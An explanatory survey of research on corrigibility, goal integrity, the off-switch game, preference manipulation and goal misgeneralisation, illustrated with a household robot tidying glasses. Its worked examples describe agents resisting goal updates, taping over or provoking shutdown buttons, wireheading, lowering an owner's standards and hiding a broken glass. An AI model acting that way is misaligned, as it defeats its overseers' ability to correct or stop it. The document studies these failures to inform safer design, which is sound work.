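Suppose a robot's goal is to have as many glasses as possible on the low shelf, and it puts ten there every evening. Its owner has just had a baby, so she plans to give it the opposite goal tomorrow. Over the next thirty evenings, the robot will put 300 glasses on the low shelf if its goal stays the same and none if the goal changes. Even if blocking the update meant losing a week of tidying, the robot would still put 230 more glasses there than if it accepted the change. Its current goal therefore gives it a reason to block the update, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

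Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, generalises this argument. He uses "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them, and he expects almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this aim goal-content integrity and counts it among the instrumentally convergent goals, which are useful steps towards almost any final goal.

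A buyer would want some of this protection against goal changes, since otherwise a dinner guest could give the robot a new job. But the argument applies equally to the guest and the owner. Either could reduce the number of glasses on the low shelf, and the robot's goal depends only on that number. A robot that keeps its goal very well can therefore lack goal integrity, because it resists the maker's corrections as firmly as a stranger's meddling.

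### Which goals judge the future

Whether a machine keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates its plans. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent whose every action both affects the world and selects the utility function or policy the agent will use at the next step. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any such change at any time.

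Their hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a goal that every outcome fully satisfies. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently. After that it has no reason to play well and only needs to make sure nobody changes the setting back. A hedonistic kitchen robot could leave the glasses in the sink and still give itself the highest score.

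A realistic agent judges the future by its current goal, and correctly predicts that its later actions will follow whatever goal it adopts. It foresees the glasses in the sink, counts them as failures and so keeps its goal. Everitt and his co-authors prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every policy it switches to will also be optimal by the original goal. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't rewrite its goal if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict gain. The later theorem does not need that condition.

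Their third agent, the ignorant one, also uses its present goal but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes about itself. It rates a plan the same with or without a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent performs best, but only if its original goal was right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it will resist designers who want to fix a mistake in that goal. If the designers meant the goal to develop as the agent learned, the agent also has a reason to stop learning. A robot that judges everything by its current estimate of its owner's wishes would do best by that estimate if it never updated it. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the evidence, so a realistic robot could keep its goal intact and still point its camera at a photograph of a full shelf instead of the real one.

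### The corrigibility problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for a machine with no reason to resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that its programmers can still correct any new system it builds or becomes.

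Penalties for bad behaviour can leave the incentive for it in place. A machine with a penalty for deception, for example, still gains by changing its programmers' beliefs in some way that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and his co-authors compare adding such a penalty to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread.

"Corrigibility" studies a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and sets five requirements for the agent's utility function. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button. It should give the agent no reason to prevent the press and no reason to cause it. It should make the agent build only successors that also obey the button. Otherwise, it should make the agent do its normal job.

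The requirement that the robot not prevent the owner from pressing the shutdown button conflicts with the requirement that it not cause her to press it. Suppose the robot values a normal evening at 10 and a shutdown at 2, and there is a 0.3 chance that she presses the button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6. If it tapes over the button, which reduces the evening's value by 1, it gets 9. If the value of a shutdown is raised to 20, leaving the button alone is worth 13, but the robot can get close to 20 by dropping plates until she presses it. The robot has no incentive to do either only when a shutdown is worth about 10, and that figure changes whenever the value it expects from staying on changes.

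Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, gives the robot a credit when someone presses the shutdown button. The credit adjusts automatically so that shutting down is worth as much as the robot would have expected had nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues prove that a robot with their version of this rule shuts down when told to, and won't accept a worse result in its normal job just to change the chance of a press.

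It has two other faults. One is that the agent gains by arranging its own shutdown whenever things go badly. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the credit for a press rises to 10 and the plan is worth 10 whichever way the coin lands.

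The other fault is that the agent won't give up anything, however small, to keep new software it creates responsive to the button. This matters for robots that write or revise their own skills, because a carrying skill that never checks for the stop signal might run slightly faster.

Even "shut down" is hard to define. Soares and his co-authors ask whether a machine that controls heavy building equipment should stop at once if doing so endangers people nearby. A home robot carrying a pan of boiling water raises the same problem. They concluded in 2015 that no known proposal met all five requirements.

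### The off-switch game

Another approach makes the robot unsure whether its plan is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants what its owner wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to let it continue or switch it off.

Say the robot is about to throw out a heap of papers on the kitchen table. With probability 0.7 they are rubbish, and clearing them is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.3 the heap includes something she needs, and throwing it out is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it expects

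$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1.$$

If it waits, and she always chooses correctly, she lets it throw out rubbish and stops it otherwise:

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7.$$

Waiting is better than acting by 6 and better than switching off by 7. The paper defines the robot's incentive to defer as the smaller of these differences, which here is 6. It proves that the incentive is always positive if the human never errs and the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly, because the robot then loses nothing by waiting and gains information from her decision.

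Real owners make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly at a rate $e$, whatever is in the heap, waiting is worth

$$0.7(1-e) \times 10 + 0.3e \times (-20) = 7 - 13e.$$

This equals 1 when $e$ is 6/13, or about 0.46, so in this example the robot should defer to anyone who does slightly better than a coin toss.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under its formula, a person who wrongly saves the rubbish 27% of the time would wrongly let the robot throw out needed papers only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4, compared with 3.5 if she made both mistakes 27% of the time. Some people are poor judges even when a lot is at stake. The paper gives the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch.

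The result depends heavily on how unsure the robot is. If it is certain that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth $10(1-e)$, so it gains nothing by deferring to someone who never errs and loses by deferring to anyone else. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states that the probabilities are the robot's subjective beliefs, while the human knows the true value. Those beliefs can be badly wrong. The robot in the previous section became 98% sure of the wrong shelf after misreading two evenings. A robot that was 98% sure the papers were rubbish would stop deferring to anyone who errs more than about 4% of the time.

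A maker can't fix this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that is too unsure can't tell which plans are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn only from the human. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide what to do.

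Soares and his co-authors had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine a machine that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The machine would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to measure. A home robot may likewise be unsure what its owner wants and still resist changes to how it works that out.

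### When a robot should disobey

A robot that knows its owner makes mistakes will sometimes do better by ignoring her orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order literally with one that uses the orders to estimate what its owner wants and then does whatever best fits that estimate. They prove that the best possible robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does strictly better unless the owner is perfectly rational. As this robot learns, it becomes less obedient, eventually following her orders only when they are right.

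That result assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct. In the paper's simulations, where software agents chose among ten actions, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than the one that simply followed orders.

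For example, an owner might tell the robot to leave the dishes in the sink because the baby is asleep next door. If the robot's model includes tidiness and hygiene but not noise, it cannot represent any wishes that would make this order sensible. It therefore treats the order as a mistake and starts washing up.

Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this fault. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the robot's model is complete, the answer should nearly always be yes. Frequent mismatches are a sign that the model is missing something, and the robot should then go on obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

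They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. There is now a benchmark for this question, *When Robots Say No* (2025). It seems reasonable for a home robot to obey every order to stop and to use judgement only about orders to do something, since a mistaken stop usually does little harm. That judgement does not extend to the maker's safety limits, which apply even when the robot has understood its owner perfectly.

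### Owners whose wishes change

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person. The condition about influence matters because a robot can obey its owner completely while changing what she asks for.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalises this problem. Instead of being fixed, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind $\theta_t$ at time $t$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can alter this state. The same event can therefore earn different scores depending on which of her states of mind is used to score it.

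To see how this could work at home, imagine an owner who marks the robot out of 10 each evening for how clean the glasses are. She is fussy, and gives 6 for careful washing and 3 for careless washing. But after fourteen evenings of streaky glasses she stops minding, and from then on she gives 9 whatever the robot does. Over thirty evenings, the three obvious standards give these totals:

| Whose marks count | Score to maximise | Careful robot | Careless robot |
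|---|---|---|---|
| The owner as she was at the start (initial) | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | 180 | 90 |
| The owner as she is each evening (current) | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | 180 | 186 |
| The owner as she is at the end (final) | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | 180 | 270 |

Under the current standard, careless washing earns the robot a higher score once it plans more than 28 evenings ahead. Carroll and his co-authors prove a general version for cases where the person changes once and irreversibly. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the robot could get without it, a robot that plans far enough ahead will score higher by causing the change. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time already use something close to this standard.

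A shorter planning period removes some of these incentives and creates others. If the robot's goal is only to get a good mark tonight, it has no incentive to spend a fortnight lowering her standards, but it does have an incentive to hide a glass it has just broken. Carroll et al. give the example of clickbait, which gains attention now but loses trust later, a loss that a system planning only one step ahead doesn't take into account.

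The final standard is based on the sensible idea that people often judge better in hindsight. But it ignores every objection the owner had along the way, so the robot gains even more by changing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues think this standard resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, and suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

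The initial standard favours careful washing here, but it binds the owner to wishes she has since dropped. Carroll and his co-authors describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that instruction and order some. If the assistant always follows her initial wishes, she can never change her mind. The new mother would have the same problem, because her robot would keep putting glasses where she wanted them before the baby came. Asking her again periodically may not help if the robot has already influenced her answer.

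The initial standard does not rule out influence either. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike living as one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

The paper compares five more standards, each with a drawback. A robot could follow the wishes its owner would have developed without it, but then it would not help her develop better ones. It could avoid influencing her at all, which may leave it with almost nothing to do, or look only one step ahead, which has the problems described above. The maker could declare one set of wishes correct, but someone has to choose that set. The most cautious standard accepts a plan only if every version of the owner who could result would prefer it to the robot doing nothing. In many of the paper's examples, doing nothing is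 the only plan that meets this standard.

More data about the owner wouldn't remove the difficulty. Carroll and his co-authors assume that the robot already knows every version of her and how its actions affect which one she becomes, but someone still has to choose the standard. The scores don't determine that choice either. In a version of the example with exercises after a hip operation instead of streaky glasses, the patient gives the robot 3 every day for a fortnight of nagging, then 9 once he can walk without pain. The scores are the same as before, but most people would approve of this influence.

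Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of influence are acceptable. Requiring changes to be authorised is a partial answer. If the owner says she no longer cares about streaks, the robot can reasonably wash faster. If it only notices that her marks went up after two weeks of its own bad work, it shouldn't treat the higher marks as permission to wash faster. To tell these cases apart, it would need a record of how it behaved before her marks changed.

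### How much of this applies to present robots

Soares and his co-authors note that it is easy to make simple agents shut down when someone presses a button. The problem they study arises only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking its programmers out of pressing the button. A network trained to copy demonstrations chooses its next movement from camera images and an instruction. It doesn't compare a future in which the maker updates it with one in which the maker doesn't, so it never makes the calculation about 300 glasses. An ordinary stop button that cuts power to the motors also works whatever the robot's goals are.

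Current robots that revise their own notes and skills are closest to Everitt's ignorant agent, which changes itself without predicting how its later behaviour will change. These robots are more likely to lose an intended goal by accident than to resist correction of a wrong one.

A planner built on a general-purpose language model is a harder case. It reads its rules as text and could in principle reason about a planned change to them. Such a planner may not maximise any fixed utility function, so a maker can't use these theorems to predict whether it would resist the change and has to test it instead.

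The argument about influence assumes much less about the robot. The robot doesn't have to plan over its own goals or represent its owner's mind, because behaviours can be compared during training. If a maker collects monthly ratings from thousands of homes and keeps whichever behaviour scores best, it may select robots whose owners have learned to expect less. The maker would have to inspect some of the glasses as well as the ratings to find out.

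## Experiments on learning household preferences

In the theory above, a robot keeps a probability for each thing its owner might want. Most recent experiments are simpler. Researchers give a language model a few facts about a person, let it infer the rest from general knowledge, and count how often the robot then does what that person wanted.

### A rule from a few examples

TidyBot, an early robot of this kind, was an arm on a wheeled base that picked things up off the floor (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023). The user typed in where a few objects go, for example a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. A variant of the language model GPT-3 condensed these examples into a rule, light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applied it to clothes the user hadn't mentioned.

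Four examples aren't enough to determine the rule. They also fit "dark shirts in the closet, everything else in the drawer", which would put black socks in the drawer. The language model chooses between the rules based on what it has learned about how people sort clothes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a robot needs some such assumption. Nobody wrote the assumption down in this case, but the user can read the rule the model produces.

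Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, with 672 example placements and 672 more for the model to predict. Without any examples, the model chose the right place for 45.6% of the new objects. Its guesses were sensible but didn't match the user's preferences. It got 78.5% right when it saw the examples and answered directly, and 91.2% when it first stated a rule. Rules written by people raised this to 97.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from the model writing bad rules. Some of its rules just listed the example objects. Others merged places, so that "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" became "drawers". If a rule merged "low shelf" and "high shelf" into "shelves", the robot could put a knife within a child's reach.

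Forty people from the researchers' institutions compared TidyBot's placements with those of the strongest rival method. They preferred TidyBot's in 46.9% of comparisons and the rival's in 19.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They judged which placements better fitted a set of preferences shown on a screen, so the comparison didn't test whether they would want a robot using either method at home.

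The physical robot then tidied eight arrangements of real objects, three times each, and put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. Its cameras located 92.5% of the objects. Of those, it classified 95.5% correctly and handled 96.2% successfully, and the language model chose the right destination for every category it received. Multiplying the three percentages gives 85%, so errors in locating, classifying and handling objects account for all the failures. But every test object had a correct place among the available containers, so the experiment included no case like the paring knife, where following the rule is a mistake.

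TidyBot's vision also depends on the rule. Its image classifier, CLIP, chooses only among the categories that the rule mentions, which was more accurate than choosing among the names of the objects in the scene (95.5% against 70.7%). However, CLIP always picks one of these categories, even when none fits. If the owner's rule covers only crockery and food, CLIP will classify a paring knife as one of the two.

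### Whose preferences count as correct

Wu and colleagues used the language model without retraining it. In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) retrained one on Housekeep, a benchmark in which a simulated robot explores a house and puts misplaced objects where they belong. The robot records what it finds in each room, and the language model receives a description of this record and outputs steps such as "pick up pan".

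The training has two stages. In the first, a program that is given the correct places produces demonstration plans, and the model learns to copy them. Each plan either explores the rooms or moves a single object. In the second, the model tries training tasks by itself. Han and colleagues keep the plans that moved an object to a correct place, train the model further on those, and repeat. Moving only one object per plan keeps wrong placements out of the training examples, since a longer plan might put the pan in the right place and the kettle in the wrong one.

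The success rate is the net gain in correctly placed objects, divided by the number misplaced at the start. If five objects are out of place and the robot fixes three but misplaces one that was already right, it scores (3 − 1)/5, or 40%. A robot that only misplaces objects scores below zero. Han and colleagues report an increase of more than 30% over existing language-model planners. They presumably mean percentage points, because a proportional increase makes little sense on a scale that can go negative.

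I would hesitate to call this personalisation. Housekeep uses human annotators' judgements of where objects belong, and Wu and colleagues list it among works that average over many users to learn where objects typically go. On that reading, the retrained planner learned where people tend to keep their mugs. That would be a good factory setting, but an owner with unusual habits would still have to teach them to the robot.

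### Remembering at the right moment

A robot can store a preference and then fail to use it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduces MEMENTO, which tests for this failure with 438 tasks for a four-legged robot in 12 simulated scenes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, generated the personal facts used in the test.

In the first stage, the instruction contains everything the robot needs, including which cup is the user's favourite. The second stage repeats the scene and goal, but the instruction mentions only "my favourite cup", and a similar cup of another colour stands nearby. The drop in success between the stages measures how well the planner uses its memory. The simulator supplies perfect vision and movement. The planner always receives five memories, including the relevant one, so a failed memory search can't explain its errors.

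Success fell further when a task needed two memories. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with the four larger models. Its last column gives the percentage we calculated for two-memory tasks by assuming that each half succeeds as often as a one-memory task.

| Planner's language model | Full instruction | One memory | Two memories | Expected for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 85.1 | 63.9 | 72 |
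| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72b | 91.0 | 67.2 | 36.1 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 90.0 | 66.7 | 8.3 | 44 |

Much of the fall therefore occurs because a two-memory task gives the model two chances to fail. The percentages imply that there were only 36 such tasks, so GPT-4o's shortfall from 72% to 64% is three tasks and could be luck. Llama's shortfall is far too large to be luck, and the model seems unable to combine memories that it can often use separately.

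The planners were fairly good at facts about single objects and much worse at routines such as "my remote work setup". When they failed to use a stored routine, they fell back on common sense. In one case, the robot put toys on the table in the TV room, although the user's stored habit was to have them on a bench at playtime. Supplying more memories at once made every model worse. Summarising the memories didn't help the larger models much, and it cut the success rate of the small Llama 3.1 8b from 63.3% to 43.3%, apparently because the summaries left out worked examples. A separate profile linking the user's objects, places and routines helped all the models.

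Suppose one note in a kitchen robot's memory reads "keep things on the low shelf" and another reads "my grandson can open the low cupboards". The planner must use both notes to put a knife in the right place. Even the best of the models tested, which date from 2024, failed about a third of the tasks that required two memories. Newer models would probably do better, but a maker still shouldn't let a safety limit depend on the robot connecting two notes.

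### Asking first and taking correction afterwards

So far the preferences have stayed the same. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, study people who change their minds. Their method, PAHF, works in three steps:

1. Before acting, the agent searches its notes about the user. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks a question and stores the answer.
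2. It acts on the request, the notes it found and any answer it has just received.
3. If the user objects to the result, a language model decides whether the objection contains a lasting preference. If it does, the agent rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if nothing is similar enough.

In one example, Kate asks for her favourite drink, and the agent asks what it is and learns that it is Coke. The next day she is sleepy and wants a drink. The agent brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she has switched to coffee. The agent would not have asked her on the third day, because it had a clear note of her preference and no reason to doubt it.

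Liang and colleagues turn this into a bound on mistakes. Let $T$ be the number of requests, $K$ the number of times the user's preferences change, and $\gamma$ the fraction of requests that are ambiguous. The agent may ask up to $k$ questions about an ambiguous request, each of which splits the remaining possibilities evenly among $m$ answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

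$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

If one evening in five is ambiguous, a year of nightly tidying includes 73 ambiguous evenings. Ignoring constants, asking one four-way question on each would leave about 18 mistakes, and asking two would leave about 5. If the user changes their mind twice, that adds two more. The proof assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after each change and that the correction reveals the right action. Without correction afterwards, the first term is no longer $K$, and errors grow in proportion to $T$, because an agent that only asks beforehand can repeat the same mistake for as long as it is confident.

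The experiments used 40 simulated users for household and office tasks, such as fetching a drink, and 20 for online shopping. For the household tasks, a language model played each user from a written profile with a usual preference and many exceptions. The agent, built on GPT-4o, learned from them, took a test without feedback, and then met the same users with altered profiles before a second test. These are the percentages of test tasks it got right:

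| Agent | Household, original profile | Household, altered profile | Shopping, original profile | Shopping, altered profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Takes correction only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand ended up worse than one with no memory at all. It had stored confident notes, stopped asking, and kept acting on preferences that its users no longer had. Shopping was kinder to it. There it scored 56.0% after the change, about twice the score without memory, although still well below the agents that took correction. So "asking first fails when preferences change" is right for the household tasks and too strong as a general law. (The agent without memory also did better on the altered household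 profiles than on the original ones, so it's safer to compare agents within a column than across columns.)

After the change, the agent that both asked questions and took correction scored 68.8% on the household tasks, against 68.3% for the agent that only took correction, a difference within the margin of error. Asking helped earlier, when the agent didn't yet know its users and would otherwise have had to learn from its mistakes.

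Learning from mistakes is fine when the robot puts a mug on the wrong shelf, because the owner can correct it and the mistake is only a brief annoyance. If the robot misplaces an insulin pen, a child may find it before anyone corrects the mistake. PAHF also makes no change unless the owner says something, so it learns nothing from an owner who silently moves her mugs back every morning, or from the owner in the previous section who has stopped noticing streaky glasses.

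### Preferences within the maker's limits

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the maker's limits separate from the user's preferences in the robot's planning. The robot treats each decision as a list of unknowns, such as where to put the plate and how to hold the arm, with constraints that the answers must satisfy. Engineers write the constraints for safety and competence, for example that the arm must not hit anything. Usually many answers satisfy all of these, so the robot can learn further constraints from the user and look for an answer that meets both sets.

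In the kitchen, the maker's constraints might require that an object fit the space, that the robot's arm can reach it, and that blades and medicines stay out of a child's reach. Both the low shelf and the high shelf meet these constraints for a mug, so the robot follows the owner's preference and puts it on the low shelf. The constraints rule out the low shelf for a paring knife, even if the owner asks for it every evening, because her feedback adjusts only the personal constraints.

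If the robot has learned that *everything* should go on the low shelf, no place for the knife satisfies both sets of constraints. Silver and colleagues have the robot switch to a default fallback when it finds no answer, though in their experiments it always found one. A kitchen robot whose fallback is to leave things alone would leave the knife on the worktop. The maker could instead penalise each departure from the owner's wishes, so that the robot picks the permitted place she would mind least. Silver and colleagues mention penalties as a more natural way to handle some preferences, but they don't settle how to combine several of them.

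The same separation lets the robot experiment. When it has permission to explore, it solves

$$\max_{v}\ \frac{1}{|C_p|}\sum_{c \in C_p} H\big(c(v)\big)\quad\text{subject to every constraint from the maker,}$$

where $v$ is a possible plan, $C_p$ is the set of personal constraints and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unsure the robot is whether the plan would satisfy the user. If it is 95% sure that she likes mugs on the low shelf, trying another mug there has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. If it is 50% sure about the measuring jug, trying that has an entropy of 1 bit, so it tries the jug. It never tries the knife on the low shelf, however curious this formula might otherwise make it.

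Silver and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones in simulations of cooking, dusting and fetching books. It learned faster and satisfied the simulated users better in all three. In the book task, a robot that always acted on its best guess kept choosing the first book and handover position that worked, so it never learned what else the user liked.

They also ran a web study in which 60 people considered five meals with a feeding robot. Before each meal, participants compared two sets of choices about things like plate position, sauce and how the robot should know they were ready for a bite. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the personalised set to one based on general knowledge alone. One participant then had a fifth meal with a real robot. It placed the plate so the arm wouldn't block the person's view, and when the experimenters added a drink, it moved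 both to keep the view clear. It is encouraging that the robot applied a preference to a new object, but the demonstration involved only one person and one meal.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the method's safety depends on the developers getting the constraints right. (A runtime shield, which checks actions during operation, is a separate protection.) Still, of the designs in this section, this one comes closest to what goal integrity requires, because learning about the owner cannot loosen the maker's limits.

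### A few robots for many owners

A maker with ten thousand customers may not want to train a different robot for each, since it would have to test every one. But a single policy for everyone ignores people with unusual preferences. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues propose a compromise. They sort users into a few groups and learn one representative reward function for each group.

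Each user watches a few short clips of a robot moving and rates each one good or bad. The method first trains a network on everyone's clips without the ratings, so that the network learns how the robot moves before it is trained on ratings that may contain errors. The method then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward function best explains their ratings and retraining each group's reward function on its members' ratings. Once these steps converge, it trains one policy per group.

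Suppose an owner who has rated three clips is being assigned to one of two groups. Group A's reward function gives her ratings probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and group B's gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.504 and 0.12. If both groups were equally likely initially, the probability that she belongs in A is 0.504/0.624, or 0.81, so she joins A. Her ratings also keep a small weight in group B. This "leak" keeps a small group's reward function from overfitting to its few members.

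The test used four simulated walking machines and 30 scripted users, who each rated 50 or 100 clips. The users differed in how much they cared about qualities such as steadiness and saving energy. With accurate ratings, dividing the users into three or five groups worked better for them than a single shared policy or a separate reward function for each user. The separate functions did badly because 50 ratings are too few to learn one person's preferences reliably. The advantage of grouping largely remained when Kim and colleagues corrupted 16% or 28% of the ratings.

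Some users still had low satisfaction scores. With the four-legged machine, average satisfaction was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst-off 30% of users averaged only 0.17. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work, and the experiment did not involve housework.

A home robot's maker could test five policies thoroughly before release, but an owner would get her group's habits along with her own. A grandmother whose grandson visits on Sundays might rate clips just as childless households do, and she may never have rated a clip that showed a knife. Her group's reward function would then not account for the boy, which is another reason to keep the maker's limits outside that function.

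### What the scores leave out

All these experiments measure how well the robot serves a preference that somebody has stated, rated or written into a program. This can reward the wrong behaviour. If the owner's examples put everything on the low shelf, a benchmark like TidyBot's would count putting the paring knife there as correct and putting it in its block as an error. A robot could score 100% and still break the maker's safety limit every time it put the knife away.

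The scores also don't show whether a change came from someone entitled to make it. PAHF keeps separate notes for each user, but its experiment gives the agent the speaker's identity, so it doesn't test whether a dinner guest could rewrite the owner's notes.

The simulated users make the work cheap and repeatable, but also too easy in some ways. A scripted user knows what she wants, and PAHF's simulated users answer questions and object when the agent gets something wrong. Their preferences change abruptly between phases. A real owner's preferences may change over several months, and she may contradict herself, perhaps without noticing.

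None of these studies followed a real household for weeks. Researchers who do so could record which of the robot's actions residents undo as well as what they say, because the two may conflict. For example, an owner might tell the robot that the shelves are fine and then move some of the mugs.

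## Experiments in which robots learned a different goal from the one taught

A robot can do well on all of an owner's accurate examples and corrections without having learned what she meant, because several goals may fit them equally well. If the mugs always stand to the left of the sink, "fetch a mug" and "fetch whatever is to the left of the sink" lead to the same movements until somebody moves the mugs. In the experiments below, researchers deliberately made changes of this kind, mostly in simulation, and observed where the robot went.

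### From a coin to a bad guide

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the best-known example, in which software agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game where a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end. They still avoided the obstacles, so the cause wasn't a lack of skill. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

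The same researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The target in training was always both yellow and a line, so the result depended on whether this kind of network learns colour or shape more readily.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a set order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that one too, although each wrong visit brought a negative reward that it could observe. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This did less harm, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero, while the agent that skilfully followed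 the wrong bot kept losing points.

### A reward that fits the preferences and spoils the behaviour

The reward was correct in both of those experiments, but a reward learned from people's preferences can be wrong even when it predicts those preferences almost perfectly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

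The researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward for each task. They mixed random movements into the expert's behaviour to produce runs ranging from good to useless. A program, rather than people, compared runs in pairs and marked the better one according to the true reward. A neural network learned a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons, using the noisy-choice model described earlier. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward alone and judged it by the true one.

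| Task | New comparisons ranked correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The comparisons in the second column came from runs that the network had not trained on, so it had not simply memorised the answers. The policies trained on the learned reward had also learned to score well by it, but on the feeding task this meant doing the wrong thing. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward, while the one trained on the true reward scored 124. By the true reward, the first policy scored −27 and the second scored 129.

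In the feeding task, let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it. The true reward rises as $|d|$ falls, but the reward the network learned mostly rose as $d$ fell, even below zero. Both rewards are higher for a spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth than for one 20 centimetres in front. A spoon 30 centimetres behind the mouth gets a lower true reward than either, but a higher learned reward. Nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front, so the two rewards hardly ever disagreed about which run in a comparison was better. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

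More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. The 52,326 comparisons match exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, so the network had presumably seen only a few hundred runs. The network could have represented the true goal but learned a different one. This differs from a failure described in the theory of preference learning, in which a robot goes wrong because the true goal is missing from its hypotheses.

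Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to find out what makes the problem worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant measurements the network received. Good runs happened to involve slightly faster joints, so the learned reward favoured speed, and the arm folded up and spun. Removing the irrelevant measurements didn't help with feeding, where the misleading measurement was the distance to the mouth.
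- **Noisy preferences.** The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, or simulated a person who chose somewhat at random, discounted the early part of each run or skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the resulting behaviour got much worse. One reward function with 99.5% accuracy gave worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.
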